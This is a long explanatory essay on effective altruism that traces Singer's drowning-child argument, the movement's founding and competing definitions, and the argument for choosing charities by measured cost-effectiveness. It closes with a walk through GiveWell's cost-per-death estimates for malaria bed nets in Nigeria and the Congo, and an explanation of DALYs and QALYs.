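# Effective altruism as a principle and as a community: the case for giving by measured effectiveness

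## Effective altruism as an idea and as a movement: the background

Effective altruism is the idea that people who give to help others should use evidence to choose the option that does the most good for the money. The name also refers to a social movement of donors, researchers, charities and foundations that took shape in Britain and the United States between about 2007 and 2012. Moral philosophers had long argued about whether well-off people must give to the poor, and how much. Effective altruists focus on which charity should get the money, a question that arises even for someone who has already decided to give.

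Suppose a donor in Boston has $12,500 to give away. They could give it to Make-A-Wish Massachusetts and Rhode Island, the local chapter of a charity that grants wishes to children with critical illnesses. Nearly half of the wishes are trips to a Disney resort. According to the chapter's *FY25 Fact Sheet* (2026), a wish cost $12,500 on average in the year to August 2025. The sheet also mentions a four-year-old with a brain tumour who wishes to be a superhero.

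The other candidate is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets that protect sleeping families from malaria-carrying mosquitoes. A net costs about $6 to provide. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Our Top Charities* (2025), estimates that the money it sent to the foundation between 2022 and 2024 saved one life for every $5,500 on average. The donor's $12,500 will pay for either one wish or about two thousand nets, which would save about two people's lives if GiveWell's estimate is right. Nobody will ever know exactly who those people are, but they will most likely be small children in sub-Saharan Africa.

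The $12,500 is the cost of delivering a wish, while GiveWell's figure is an estimate of the cost of saving a child's life. Wishes have results too, and the Make-A-Wish chapter reports that nine in ten medical providers have seen a wish make a child more willing to follow treatment. The $12,500 also seems to leave out some costs, since 375 wishes at that price come to $4.7 million and the chapter spent $10.5 million in the year. Even so, a wish would do more good for the same money only if one family's trip and its effects outweighed the lives of two children, or if GiveWell's estimate were badly wrong.

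A donor who picks the wish because of the four-year-old is giving intuitively, which means choosing a charity by feeling, familiarity, personal connection or a vivid appeal, without comparing results. Measured giving means choosing by an evidence-based estimate of the good a charity does per dollar. This ratio of good done to money spent is called cost-effectiveness. The labels describe how a donor chooses rather than the kind of charity, so someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation because a relative once had malaria is giving intuitively, even if the money does a great deal of good.

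The donor who pays for the wish does something kind and makes a sick child happier. Whether the gift is also a mistake depends partly on facts: how much charities differ, whether anyone can measure the difference, and whether the superhero's appeal reflects anything that should guide giving. It also depends on a moral argument, which is difficult because most people think the donor was free to keep the $12,500 and give nothing.

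### Singer's drowning child

The best-known attack on that last belief is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972). Singer wrote about the nine million people whom a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and about £65 million had come in from all sources. Britain had given £14.75 million and had already spent over £275 million on developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

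Singer thought that ordinary citizens of rich countries were also doing wrong by not giving, and argued for it from assumptions that most of them would accept. An online *Study Guide* to the article lays the argument out in four premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by donating money that they would otherwise spend on themselves.
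3. Much of what they buy for themselves has no moral significance, so they could give it up without losing anything that matters morally.
4. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it.

It follows that they ought to donate the money and that spending it on luxuries is wrong. Singer's example is new clothes that a person buys to look well dressed rather than to keep warm. Singer considers giving that money away a duty, while most people would call it generosity.

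The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Singer supports with an example. A person walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in to save the child will muddy the person's clothes, but almost everyone agrees that the person must do it. The premise explains this judgment, since muddy clothes are insignificant and the death of a child is very bad. The premise is general, so it applies equally to a child ten thousand miles away whom a donation would save.

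Singer argues that the comparison with the pond holds even though the refugees are far away and millions of other people could help them. He denies that distance matters in itself. It used to matter in practice, because people knew better what their neighbours needed and could more easily supply it, but relief organisations with trained staff on the spot have mostly removed that excuse. The presence of other potential helpers doesn't reduce the duty either, since a walker who sees bystanders doing nothing at the pond is just as obliged to go in. Singer also rejects the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in similar circumstances gave that amount. Not everyone is giving £5, so a person who gives more will prevent suffering that would otherwise happen.

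Disregarding distance is an instance of impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal benefits, no matter who receives them or where they live. Its opposite, partiality, gives extra weight to people one has ties to, such as family, neighbours or compatriots. The Make-A-Wish chapter appeals to partiality when it promises donors that their money will help children in their own state.

Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, but a reader can accept all four premises without being a utilitarian. How much people must give depends on the wording of the fourth premise. The version above is moderate, but Singer believed a stronger one, that people must prevent bad things unless they would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. They would then have to give until another pound would cause as much suffering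 to themselves and their dependants as it relieved in Bengal. Singer argued from the moderate version because it was harder to deny and still implied that most spending on luxuries was wrong.

The philosopher John Arthur pointed out, however, that the argument never defines moral significance. In a postscript to a later edition, Singer conceded that the moderate principle therefore makes the duty too easy to escape, since a person could, without obvious irrationality, hold that being fashionably dressed matters morally. Another difficulty is that drowning children are rare, while poverty is constant. The right comparison may be with an endless row of ponds, where it seems less clearly wrong to stop and rest. The *Study Guide* answers that small sacrifices can add up to a significant one, which the moderate principle does not require anyone to make. People could then keep most of their spare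 time and money for their own projects and would still owe far more than nearly all of them give.

### From whether to give to where

All of this concerns whether to give. The 1972 article contains little about where to give beyond a short passage on population control. Some people held that famine relief only postpones starvation, because the population keeps growing. Singer replied that anyone who believes this should support organisations working on population growth rather than keep the money. He generalises the point in the postscript, writing that aid "should be of whatever type is most effective". The *Study Guide*, written when charity evaluators already existed, refers to donating to "effective charities" in the second premise and conclusion of its argument, where Singer had written about the Bengal Relief Fund.

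Singer's pond example doesn't address where to give, because it contains one child and one way to save that child. The donor in Boston could help many people but has money for only a few of them. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, writes that a person can do more good either by putting more resources into doing good or by getting more good out of the resources already set aside for it. He takes effective altruism to be about the second. A person can therefore reject Singer's conclusion, give away one per cent of a salary, and still have reason to ask where that money should go.

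Some readers see an evasion here. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, wrote that effective altruism keeps the spirit of Singer's argument but turns "moral indictment" into "an empowering investment opportunity". She argues that if effective altruism demands that people do the most good they can, it is as severe as Singer. If it asks only that they help more effectively when they do help, every decent person already agrees and it offers no new moral insight. The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because people can agree with a demand in general terms and still not act on it. If the Boston donor followed even this mild demand, the $12,500 would go to the nets.

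### The first organisations and the name

Some of the movement's founders came from finance. In the mid-2000s, eight friends in the industry wanted to donate but could not find out which charities worked. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), they asked private foundations to share what they had learned, and the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell to do the research full-time. It publishes its reasoning as well as its recommendations. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million to programmes it had assessed in 2025.

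The starting point in Oxford was philosophy. As a student, Toby Ord used to defend demanding views about poverty, and friends would retort that in that case Ord should give everything away to people starving in Africa, meaning to show that the position was absurd. Over time Ord found the suggestion more and more sensible. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* (the forum is the movement's online discussion board) records a calculation Ord did. One charity, the Fred Hollows Foundation, could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so an academic who went on living like a student could pay for around 42,000 cures over a lifetime. The calculation combined Singer's duty to give with GiveWell's kind of arithmetic, using the price of a cure to work out how many people a donor could help.

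Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge a share of their income, normally at least a tenth, to charities they judge cost-effective. Giving What We Can says that 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million between them. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started a second organisation, 80,000 Hours, to advise people on doing good through their careers. The name refers to the number of hours in an average working life.

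Career advice made the idea of counterfactual impact prominent. The counterfactual impact of a donation, or any other act, is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Srinivasan retells MacAskill's example of a doctor who works in a poor country for forty years and saves the equivalent of 300 lives. If the doctor had not taken the job, somebody else probably would have and would have saved most of the same people, so the doctor's counterfactual impact is only the remainder. Someone in finance who gave the Against Malaria Foundation $50,000 a year over the same period could expect to save about 580 people, at the $3,400 a life that MacAskill then estimated, and MacAskill reckoned that those people would otherwise have died. Such comparisons are less certain than they look. 80,000 Hours at first reasoned that a banker who gives generously does no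 extra harm, since another banker would fill the post anyway. It later backed away from this, partly because a new recruit may add to the number of bankers. Donations raise the same problem. If another funder would have bought the two thousand nets, the Boston donor's effect is whatever that funder does with the money instead.

By the second half of 2011, the two Oxford groups wanted to register jointly as a charity so that they could pay staff. That December, seventeen people voted on a name for the new body and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The groups did not intend the centre to have a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" spread anyway. By February 2013, according to an update to the blog post *A Name for a Movement?*, the community seemed to have settled on it. A later update cites a 2007 use of the phrase by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial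 intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist must think with the part of the brain "that processes those unexciting inky zeroes on paper", and not only with the part that responds to a struggling bird soaked in oil.

### One name for two things

A name that seventeen people chose for a legal entity thus came to mean both a way of thinking and everyone who gathered around it. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2017) describes its subject as "an idea with a community built around it" and distinguishes the two. MacAskill describes the idea as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer, with everyone's well-being counting equally. The community also has commitments outside that definition, including honesty, cooperation between people with different moral aims and, for many members, a pledge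 to give a tenth of their income.

For donors, effective altruism is the principle that money given to help others should go where the evidence shows it does the most good. The community is the people, organisations, funders, events and norms that go by that name. A retired teacher who reads GiveWell's figures and sends a cheque for bed nets each Christmas is following the principle, but may never have heard of the community. Someone can also be a regular at the community's conferences and still depart from the principle by giving to a friend's project out of loyalty, without asking what it achieves.

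Arguments about effective altruism often confuse the principle with the community. Proof that nets save far fewer lives than GiveWell estimates would count against a particular measurement, and perhaps against measured giving, however admirable the community's members were. A scandal among the members would be evidence about the community, but applying it to the principle would require a further argument. The community's choice of causes is also separate from the principle. By 2015 part of the community had turned from poverty to the risk of human extinction, above all from artificial intelligence, and Srinivasan's review takes its title from this turn. The donor with $12,500 can choose between a wish and two thousand nets without having an opinion about extinction risk.

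## What the principle says, in weaker and stronger forms

People who call themselves effective altruists disagree about how much a person has to accept to be one. Some think it is enough to be interested in how to do the most good, while others think a person must believe that well-off people have a duty to give. The nearest thing to an official definition is a short statement by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which most of the movement's leaders endorsed. MacAskill, who led the drafting, published a more precise version of his own in 2019.

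### MacAskill's two projects

MacAskill defines effective altruism as a research project and a practical one. The first is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, time or other resources. The second is to act on the findings to try to improve the world. He compares writing the definition to engineering, because he wanted a concept that fitted what the movement already did and that people with different moral views could use. He describes the result as non-normative, maximising, science-aligned, and tentatively impartial and welfarist.

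"Non-normative" means that the definition makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. MacAskill considered two such claims and left both out. One was about sacrifice, for example that everyone must give at least a tenth of their money or time. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including a sacrifice and 12.5 per cent favoured it. The other was a conditional obligation, under which nobody has to give, but anyone who does must do the most good they can without violating anyone's rights. MacAskill found this harder to dismiss, but 70 per cent of the leaders wanted no normative claim of any kind. The obligation would also rule out giving a little to a less effective charity that is dear to you, even if you had already given away most of what you own, and it is not obvious that doing so would be wrong.

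Ordinary members seem more willing to talk about duty. In a 2017 survey that 1,843 of them chose to answer, 56.5 per cent described effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. That survey offered no "both" option, the most popular answer in 2015.

The definition requires people to maximise only the good they do with what they have already set aside for that purpose, so someone who gives $100 a year and looks hard for the best use of it meets the condition.

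MacAskill uses "science-aligned" to include careful argument and theoretical models as well as data. Critics sometimes assume that effective altruists trust only randomised controlled trials, which assign people by lot to receive a programme or go without it. MacAskill replies that trusting only trials would be naïve, since nobody can run one to find the probability of human extinction in the next two centuries.

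A welfarist thinks that doing good means improving well-being. MacAskill states the impartiality condition formally. Two worlds containing exactly the same finite set of people are equally good if each person in one can be paired with a person in the other who has the same level of well-being. In their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (2020), MacAskill and the philosopher Theron Pummer give an example with three people. An outcome in which Anya has 1 unit of well-being, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100 is exactly as good as one in which Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. The condition rules out favouring people for who they are, but not for being badly off. One can still hold that an extra unit matters more when it goes to whoever has only 1.

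This last property, impartial welfarism, excludes the most people. Those who give because they value art or biodiversity for its own sake, or because they think their compatriots' well-being counts for more, are not practising effective altruism under this definition. MacAskill wanted some restriction because white supremacists could otherwise count as effective altruists, but limiting the definition to a single moral theory would have excluded much of the actual movement. He therefore treats welfarism as a working assumption, which he would drop if the community became convinced that the best way to do good might well involve something other than well-being. This part of the definition was also the least popular among the leaders, with 52.5 per cent in favour of including welfarism and impartiality and 25 per cent against.

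### From a question to a duty

Helen Toner, an early member of the movement, asks people to accept even less in the forum post *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. Toner writes that feminism answers the question of whether men and women should be equal, while effective altruism only asks, "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" On this view, the movement's favourite charities are best guesses, and its members should want to hear if some other cause is better. Toner also advises against calling oneself an effective altruist, because it sounds like a boast about one's results.

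People can ask the bare question with very different things in mind. Even a donor who thinks that only Bostonians matter can ask how to do the most good. A commenter on the post listed what seemed to be missing, including roughly equal concern for everyone and a willingness to compare all the options using evidence. Toner agreed, and replied that the post was meant to change how people felt about the idea rather than to define it. MacAskill's definition is more or less Toner's question with these additions. The Centre for Effective Altruism uses both versions. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, writes in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that the value of effective altruism lies in asking the question rather than in any fixed answer. The Centre's *CEA press kit* (2026) also sets out core principles that members are supposed to be committed to.

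Neither Toner nor MacAskill requires anyone to believe that the project is worth pursuing, but the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell does. In the blog post *Beneficentrism* (2021), Chappell coined that word for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) adds that promoting it should be among a person's central life projects, and calls the view "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Chappell claims that taking part is morally better than not, but leaves open whether it is obligatory.

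This allows for a kind of mistake that most people overlook when they argue about charity. Some acts are supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Chappell points out that one supererogatory act can still be better than another. A person who picks the worse one makes a practical mistake, but they may deserve nothing but praise, and other people generally have no business criticising them. The Boston donor who pays for the wish could be in this position.

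Chappell doubted that a decent person could deny beneficentrism and invited readers to try. *In defence of moral laxity* (2024), a blog post responding to a later invitation to disagree, argues that people have a duty to promote the welfare of those they deal with directly, such as family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours. Helping anyone further away goes beyond duty, although harming them can still be wrong. Chappell's reply put less weight on obligation, and the blogger found little to object to in it. Much of the disagreement had been about duty, which beneficentrism doesn't assert.

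In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version adds a duty to do the most good one can, and holds that this involves using a substantial amount of one's spare resources. It doesn't specify what the good consists of, so a person has to accept less about the good than on MacAskill's definition, but more about giving.

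The philosopher Brian Berkey spells out the duty. Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, lists four commitments that make someone an effective altruist:

- People's needs and interests give others strong reasons to help them.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- Efforts to improve the world should follow the best available evidence about what they achieve.
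- People who are well off have at least some obligation to contribute, whether or not they want to.

On MacAskill's definition, a multi-millionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of their income, and carefully chooses where it goes, is engaged in effective altruism. Berkey thinks that this person "cannot plausibly claim to be an effective altruist". Effective altruists criticise people who spend all their spare money on luxuries, and Berkey argues that this criticism is groundless unless those people are failing in a duty. He also finds it odd to belong to a social movement while regarding its values as optional, and doubts that anyone in the civil rights movement saw its cause that way. Both arguments are about the community, and the survey of members suggests that Berkey describes many of them correctly. But neither argument shows that a donor has to accept a duty to give before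 asking where to give.

Gabriel's thick version, the most demanding, adds that good outcomes are those with less suffering and fewer early deaths, that people should always maximise the sum of individual welfare, and that tools such as randomised trials can compare the results. Gabriel objects to it with a choice between two anti-poverty programmes. One lifts many literate men in cities out of poverty. The other works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off and harder to help, so it raises total welfare by less. Someone who only adds up welfare must fund the first, and if donors everywhere reason this way, the poorest people never get help. Berkey replies that the thick version is the thin one combined with a utilitarianism that many effective altruists happen to accept. Without that addition, they can give a widow's gain more weight than an equal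 gain for a man who is better off.

The principle for donors is that money given to help others should go where the evidence shows it does the most good. This is stronger than MacAskill's definition, which doesn't recommend anything, and resembles the conditional claim he left out. It is much weaker than Berkey's duty because it covers only money a person has already decided to give. Depending on how strong the reasons for the principle are, a donor who ignores it may be acting wrongly or may only be making the kind of blameless mistake Chappell describes.

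### Utilitarianism, sacrifice and rights

A person can follow the principle without being a utilitarian, though critics often treat effective altruism as a form of utilitarianism. The philosopher W. D. Ross, for example, believed in a duty to do as much good as possible, but thought that other duties, such as keeping promises, could override it. Many members do lean towards utilitarianism. In the 2017 survey, 52.8 per cent did, and another 12.6 per cent leaned towards some other form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, though MacAskill warns that not everyone understood the terms. The philosopher Alice Crary may be right when she argues, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, that consequentialist ideas also shape how groups such as GiveWell put effective altruism into practice.

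Utilitarians also add up benefits in a way that the principle doesn't require. MacAskill and Pummer suppose that preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of well-being and preventing a death is worth 1,000. By simple addition, sparing 200,001 people a headache produces 2,000.01 units and saving two lives produces 2,000, so preventing the headaches should come first. Many people think that no number of headaches could outweigh two deaths. But most of them would let two people die to save two million others from losing their legs. Being willing to add up benefits in cases like this is enough for comparing charities.

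The principle does not specify how much to give, and it does not require people to put strangers before themselves whenever strangers would gain more. The pledge to give a tenth of income comes from one organisation and binds only those who sign it.

Violating rights for good ends is a harder problem, because "do the most good" seems to permit it. Someone who always tried to do the most good might steal from a rich neighbour and send the money abroad. MacAskill and Pummer first answer that people can pursue effective altruism in some parts of life and not in others. They admit that this is not fully satisfactory, since a perfect effective altruist might still be a thief, so they add "without violating constraints" to their definition. Donors who accept the principle should read it with the same qualification.

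The qualification covers only what donors do themselves, so it helps less in another of Gabriel's cases, in which campaigners ask a donor to fund their push for new factory safety laws. Dangerous factory work has lifted many people out of poverty but has also killed some of them, and the new laws would put some people out of work. A donor who refuses does not obviously violate anyone's rights, so the workers' right to safe conditions affects the decision only if the donor counts it as part of the good the money could do.

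### Giving within a favourite cause

Suppose the Boston donor cares about sick children in Massachusetts, compares all the charities that help them, and gives the $12,500 to the one that achieves the most. The philosopher Amy Berg, in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?* (2018), calls this value-effective giving because it does the most for something the donor values. She calls giving overall-effective when it does the most good impartially, whatever the cause. Gabriel had suggested that the movement adapt its advice to each donor's values, and Berg examined what would happen if it did.

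Berg imagines several donors who all value access to reproductive care. Anne supports charities that provide it to very poor women in developing countries, and Beatriz supports charities in the United States. Chuck gives to the organisation where his sister works, which improves care that is already adequate in a wealthy town. Each of them chooses an effective way to promote something they sincerely value. An adviser who has agreed to work within people's values can't object that Chuck's money could do far more good elsewhere, because the same is true of Beatriz's money and perhaps even of Anne's.

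Such an adviser could still criticise Evelyn, who hears an upsetting news story on the way home and writes a cheque to a group whose flyer happens to be in the post. Evelyn hasn't checked whether the group is any good and doesn't care much about the cause. But nobody needs a movement to tell them that this is a poor way to give. Berg concludes that effective altruism would then amount only to the common-sense advice to support the better of two charities with the same goal. The essayist Freddie deBoer thinks the whole principle is trivial in roughly this way.

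The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim argues in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* that effective altruists can't consistently say they welcome many moral views and causes while criticising people who give to guide-dog charities or Make-A-Wish, because those donors may simply have different values. The forum post *Effective Altruism: An Unmanifesto* contains a similar complaint, that members treat everyone else as an effective altruist who hasn't realised it yet, when other people actually disagree with them.

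Berg seems right that a donor who finds the best children's charity in Massachusetts has used measured effectiveness to choose within a cause but hasn't followed the principle, which also applies to the choice of cause. Lim's argument shows that effective altruists who criticise this donor can't claim to be neutral about values, and have to defend the view that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Massachusetts. The donor has still done better than someone who picked a children's charity at random, and that matters on Chappell's view, which holds that some choices are simply better than others.

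However, the principle leaves more room for disagreement than Berg allows. Berg's last donor, Francis, believes that people have moral obligations only to humans and gives to the most effective famine charity, which feeds people factory-farmed meat. Berg thinks letting Francis in creates the same problem as letting Chuck in. But Francis, unlike Chuck, is trying to find out which gift does the most good, even though Francis's view of what counts is contestable. Two people can follow the principle, agree on all the evidence, and still give to different charities because only one of them thinks animals count.

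### The argument for measured giving

So far this only settles what the principle is. A donor who likes the idea of the wish can still ask why they should follow it. The argument for measured giving has four premises:

1. Charities differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar.
2. Intuition does not track these differences.
3. Measurement tracks them better.
4. A donor has strong reason to do more good when it costs no more.

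Therefore, a donor who gives to help others has strong reason to choose by measurement rather than by intuition.

The first three premises imply that measured giving does much more good than intuitive giving for the same money, and the fourth makes this a reason to prefer measured giving. "Good" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If an evaluator counts only the deaths a charity prevents, and a donor also cares about grief and loneliness, the evaluator's ranking could be accurate and still not show where the donor would do the most good by their own standard.

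The first premise is a factual claim, and testing it requires cost-effectiveness figures for many charities in a common unit. The size of the differences matters as much as their existence. If the best charity does 10 per cent more good than the one the Boston donor would otherwise have chosen, switching is worth as much as adding $1,250 to the gift. If it does ten times as much good, switching is worth as much as giving $125,000. If the differences are small, the conclusion would hold only in a weak form, and donors could reasonably follow their feelings without comparing charities.

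Support for the second premise has to come mainly from psychology, through experiments on what makes people give and comparisons between the charities they choose and the ones that achieve most. Experiments alone can't establish the premise. They might show that people give more when they see a child's face, but calling this an error assumes that seeing the face is not a good reason to give more, which is a moral claim. If intuition did track the differences in what charities achieve, donors would mostly be choosing well already, and measurement would mostly just confirm their choices.

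The third premise only compares measurement with intuition, so measurement doesn't have to be exact for the premise to be true. Suppose one charity does ten times as much good as another, and an evaluator's estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The better charity would still rank first even if its estimate were half the true value and the other's were double. Evidence for the premise would come from estimates holding up when later results come in and from independent evaluators agreeing. Without that, donors couldn't exploit the differences between charities even if they were enormous, and would have reason to fund better research but not to follow today's rankings.

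The fourth premise needs a moral argument, because no experiment can establish it. MacAskill and Pummer start with what they call the minimal view, which holds that people have some reason to help anyone and, other things being equal, more reason the larger the benefit. This is compatible with most moral theories. MacAskill thought a similar claim was too weak to define effective altruism. But the minimal view becomes interesting when combined with the first three premises, because a small change in how people choose could then make a very large difference to others.

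The minimal view is still weaker than the premise, since MacAskill and Pummer don't say how these reasons compare with reasons to favour ourselves or people close to us. The condition "when it costs no more" may also cover more than money. The wish and the nets both cost the donor $12,500, and GiveWell publishes its research free, but a donor may also lose something by giving up a cause they love. Pummer has argued that some donors have a conditional obligation to choose the better charity, which is more than the premise claims. If the premise is false, the facts about charities would still be useful to anyone who already wanted to do the most good. But they would give no reason to choose the nets to a donor who simply preferred to send the four-year-old on an adventure as a superhero.

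## How the good done per dollar is measured

A bed net costs about $6 to provide, yet GiveWell estimates that saving a life with nets costs $5,500. Evaluators call the net an output, something a charity delivers, and the saved life an outcome, a change for the people the charity wants to help. A charity can count the nets it hands out but not the lives they save, because a child who survived thanks to a net looks just like one who would have survived anyway.

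Fundraisers sometimes treat the cost of a net as the cost of saving a life. GiveWell (2017) cites the American charity Nothing But Nets, whose literature claimed that a $10 net can save a life and that a gift of $100 therefore saves ten. This would be true only if every net went to someone who would otherwise die of malaria.

### From a net to a death averted

GiveWell first estimates the cost of protecting one young child with a net, since malaria mostly kills children under five. In the Uganda example in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), delivering a net cost $4.25 and households used 63 per cent of the nets. An average of 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17 per cent of the population was under five. The cost per young child was therefore $4.25 ÷ (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), or about $22. GiveWell adds the benefits to older children and adults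 later.

Some of these children would have had a net anyway, perhaps from an antenatal or vaccination clinic, so GiveWell subtracts them. It then needs the baseline risk, the chance that a child without a net dies of malaria in a given year. Because countries with a lot of malaria often keep poor records of why people die, GiveWell combines household surveys with statistical estimates from the United Nations and the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide project to measure death and illness. GiveWell's 2023 model assumed that for every death the study attributes to malaria, malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths from other causes.

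Baseline risk varies widely by place. In GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the risk for under-fives without nets is 0.88 per cent in the parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the grant covers and 0.47 per cent in Côte d'Ivoire. All else being equal, a net would prevent almost twice as many deaths in those parts of the Congo as in Côte d'Ivoire.

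To estimate how well nets work, GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, which covered 23 randomised controlled trials. GiveWell concludes from the review that distributing nets cuts malaria cases by 45 per cent, then adjusts that figure for the place and time of each new campaign. For example, mosquitoes have become more resistant to the usual insecticide since the trials. GiveWell estimated in 2023 that this resistance makes nets 5 to 30 per cent less effective, depending on the location and the type of net.

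Nets also wear out. In the Congo, GiveWell found that more than 80 per cent of children under one slept under a net in the months after a distribution. Two years later about half did, and the predicted figure after three years was around 20 per cent. Most countries with a lot of malaria hand out new nets every three years, so a net that stays up for the whole period may give much less than three years of protection.

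### A worked example from Nigeria

The inputs below show what GiveWell expected $1 million to achieve in Nigeria. They come from *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell's write-up of a $96 million grant for mosquito nets in four African countries. GiveWell published the write-up in December 2025, but the estimates date from December 2024, before the United States cut its foreign aid.

| Step | Input | Result so far |
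|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children reached |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,600 more children under nets |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,300 child-years of protection |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria | 0.68% | 315 deaths expected without the nets |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | 173 deaths averted |

The full calculation is $1,000,000 ÷ $20.20 × 0.78 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55, or about 173 deaths averted at $5,770 each. GiveWell, using unrounded inputs, gets about 170, or $5,875 per death averted.

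Saving a life costs much more than a net mainly because most children who sleep under nets would have survived without them. In a typical year, about 7 in every 1,000 unprotected children die of malaria, and nets prevent about 4 of those deaths. So roughly 270 children must sleep under a net for a year to prevent one death.

Preventing young children's deaths makes up only half of the main benefits in GiveWell's model. Preventing deaths among older people makes up another 20 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent is extra income later in life, because children who have less malaria seem to earn more as adults. The evidence for this effect on income is weak. In its 2023 model, GiveWell based the effect on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, then cut it by 70 per cent because it doubted the studies' quality.

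GiveWell then makes three adjustments for Nigeria. It adds 53 per cent for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model, and takes off 4 per cent for factors specific to the charity and 15 per cent for the way other funders may react. Its final estimate is about $4,300 per life saved. The average for the Against Malaria Foundation is higher, at $5,500, because it covers three years of grants in many places.

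Some of the inputs are much less certain than others. GiveWell is particularly unsure of the malaria death rate, and thinks there is an even chance that the true figure lies between 0.34 and 1.02 per cent. At 0.34 per cent, the nets avert half as many deaths, and the cost per death averted, before adjustments, doubles from $5,875 to $11,750. The range for years of protection is 0.8 to 1.5. If nets protect people for only 0.8 years and GiveWell's estimate of the death rate is right, that cost is about $8,800.

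Averting a young child's death costs about $17,600 if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges and about $3,100 if both are at the top. The estimate can therefore change more than fivefold while both inputs stay within the ranges that GiveWell considers most likely. If the errors in the two inputs are unrelated, though, the chance that both are at or below the bottom of their ranges is only one in sixteen.

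### What other funders would have done

GiveWell makes the 15 per cent reduction for other funders to try to estimate counterfactual impact. If GiveWell pays for nets, the Global Fund (the world's largest funder of malaria programmes) or the American government may spend its own money elsewhere. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungible". It estimates the effect by asking health officials and other funders about their plans and looking at what they have paid for in the past.

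In Nigeria, GiveWell thought that without the grant the American programme would still distribute nets in its ten states, but only about every 48 to 55 months. With the grant, the gap between campaigns would be about 40 months. In the Congo, GiveWell made its largest grant ever in August 2026, $276 million for about 92 million nets. It expects that half of those nets would have been distributed anyway, so it credits the grant with only the other 46 million, which it estimates will avert about 67,000 deaths. Dividing the whole grant by that number gives roughly $4,100 per death averted.

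The effect of a donation also depends on how much the charity has already raised. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025), the Against Malaria Foundation spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. It spends the next $2 million in places with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but the cost that matters to a donor is the marginal cost of saving one more life, which is $8,000 once the charity has raised the first $1 million.

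GiveWell's own grants also make it harder to tell what a single donation achieved. Suppose a donor gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full. GiveWell can then give the programme $50 less and spend that money on nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets. For this reason, GiveWell publishes estimates for its grants, not for individual donations.

### Healthy years: DALYs and QALYs

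A count of deaths leaves out programmes that relieve blindness, pain or disability. Health economists include them by counting years of healthy life. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures health that people lose, and one DALY is one lost year of full health. It has two parts:

- Years of life lost: the number of years by which a death comes early.
- Years lived with disability: the number of years a person has a condition, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

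Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies thirty years early accounts for 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures the health people have. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year at a quality weight of 0.8 is 0.8 QALYs. A good treatment therefore averts DALYs and adds QALYs. Global health researchers mostly use DALYs, while QALYs are more common in decisions about which drugs a health service pays for.

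Groups that recommend charities also commonly use DALYs. The Life You Can Save's *Impact report 2025*, for example, gives an average cost of $100 per DALY averted for the health charities the organization supports.

Both units contain moral judgements as well as medical facts, because somebody has to decide how bad each condition is. DALY researchers usually ask large numbers of people which of two imaginary patients is healthier, while QALY researchers often ask how many years of life people would give up to be rid of a condition. People who have a disability may answer differently from people who only imagine it. The lists of weights also have gaps, so when GiveWell assessed a charity that treats clubfoot, a deformity that makes walking painful, it used a weight of 0.237 from another condition it thought was comparable.

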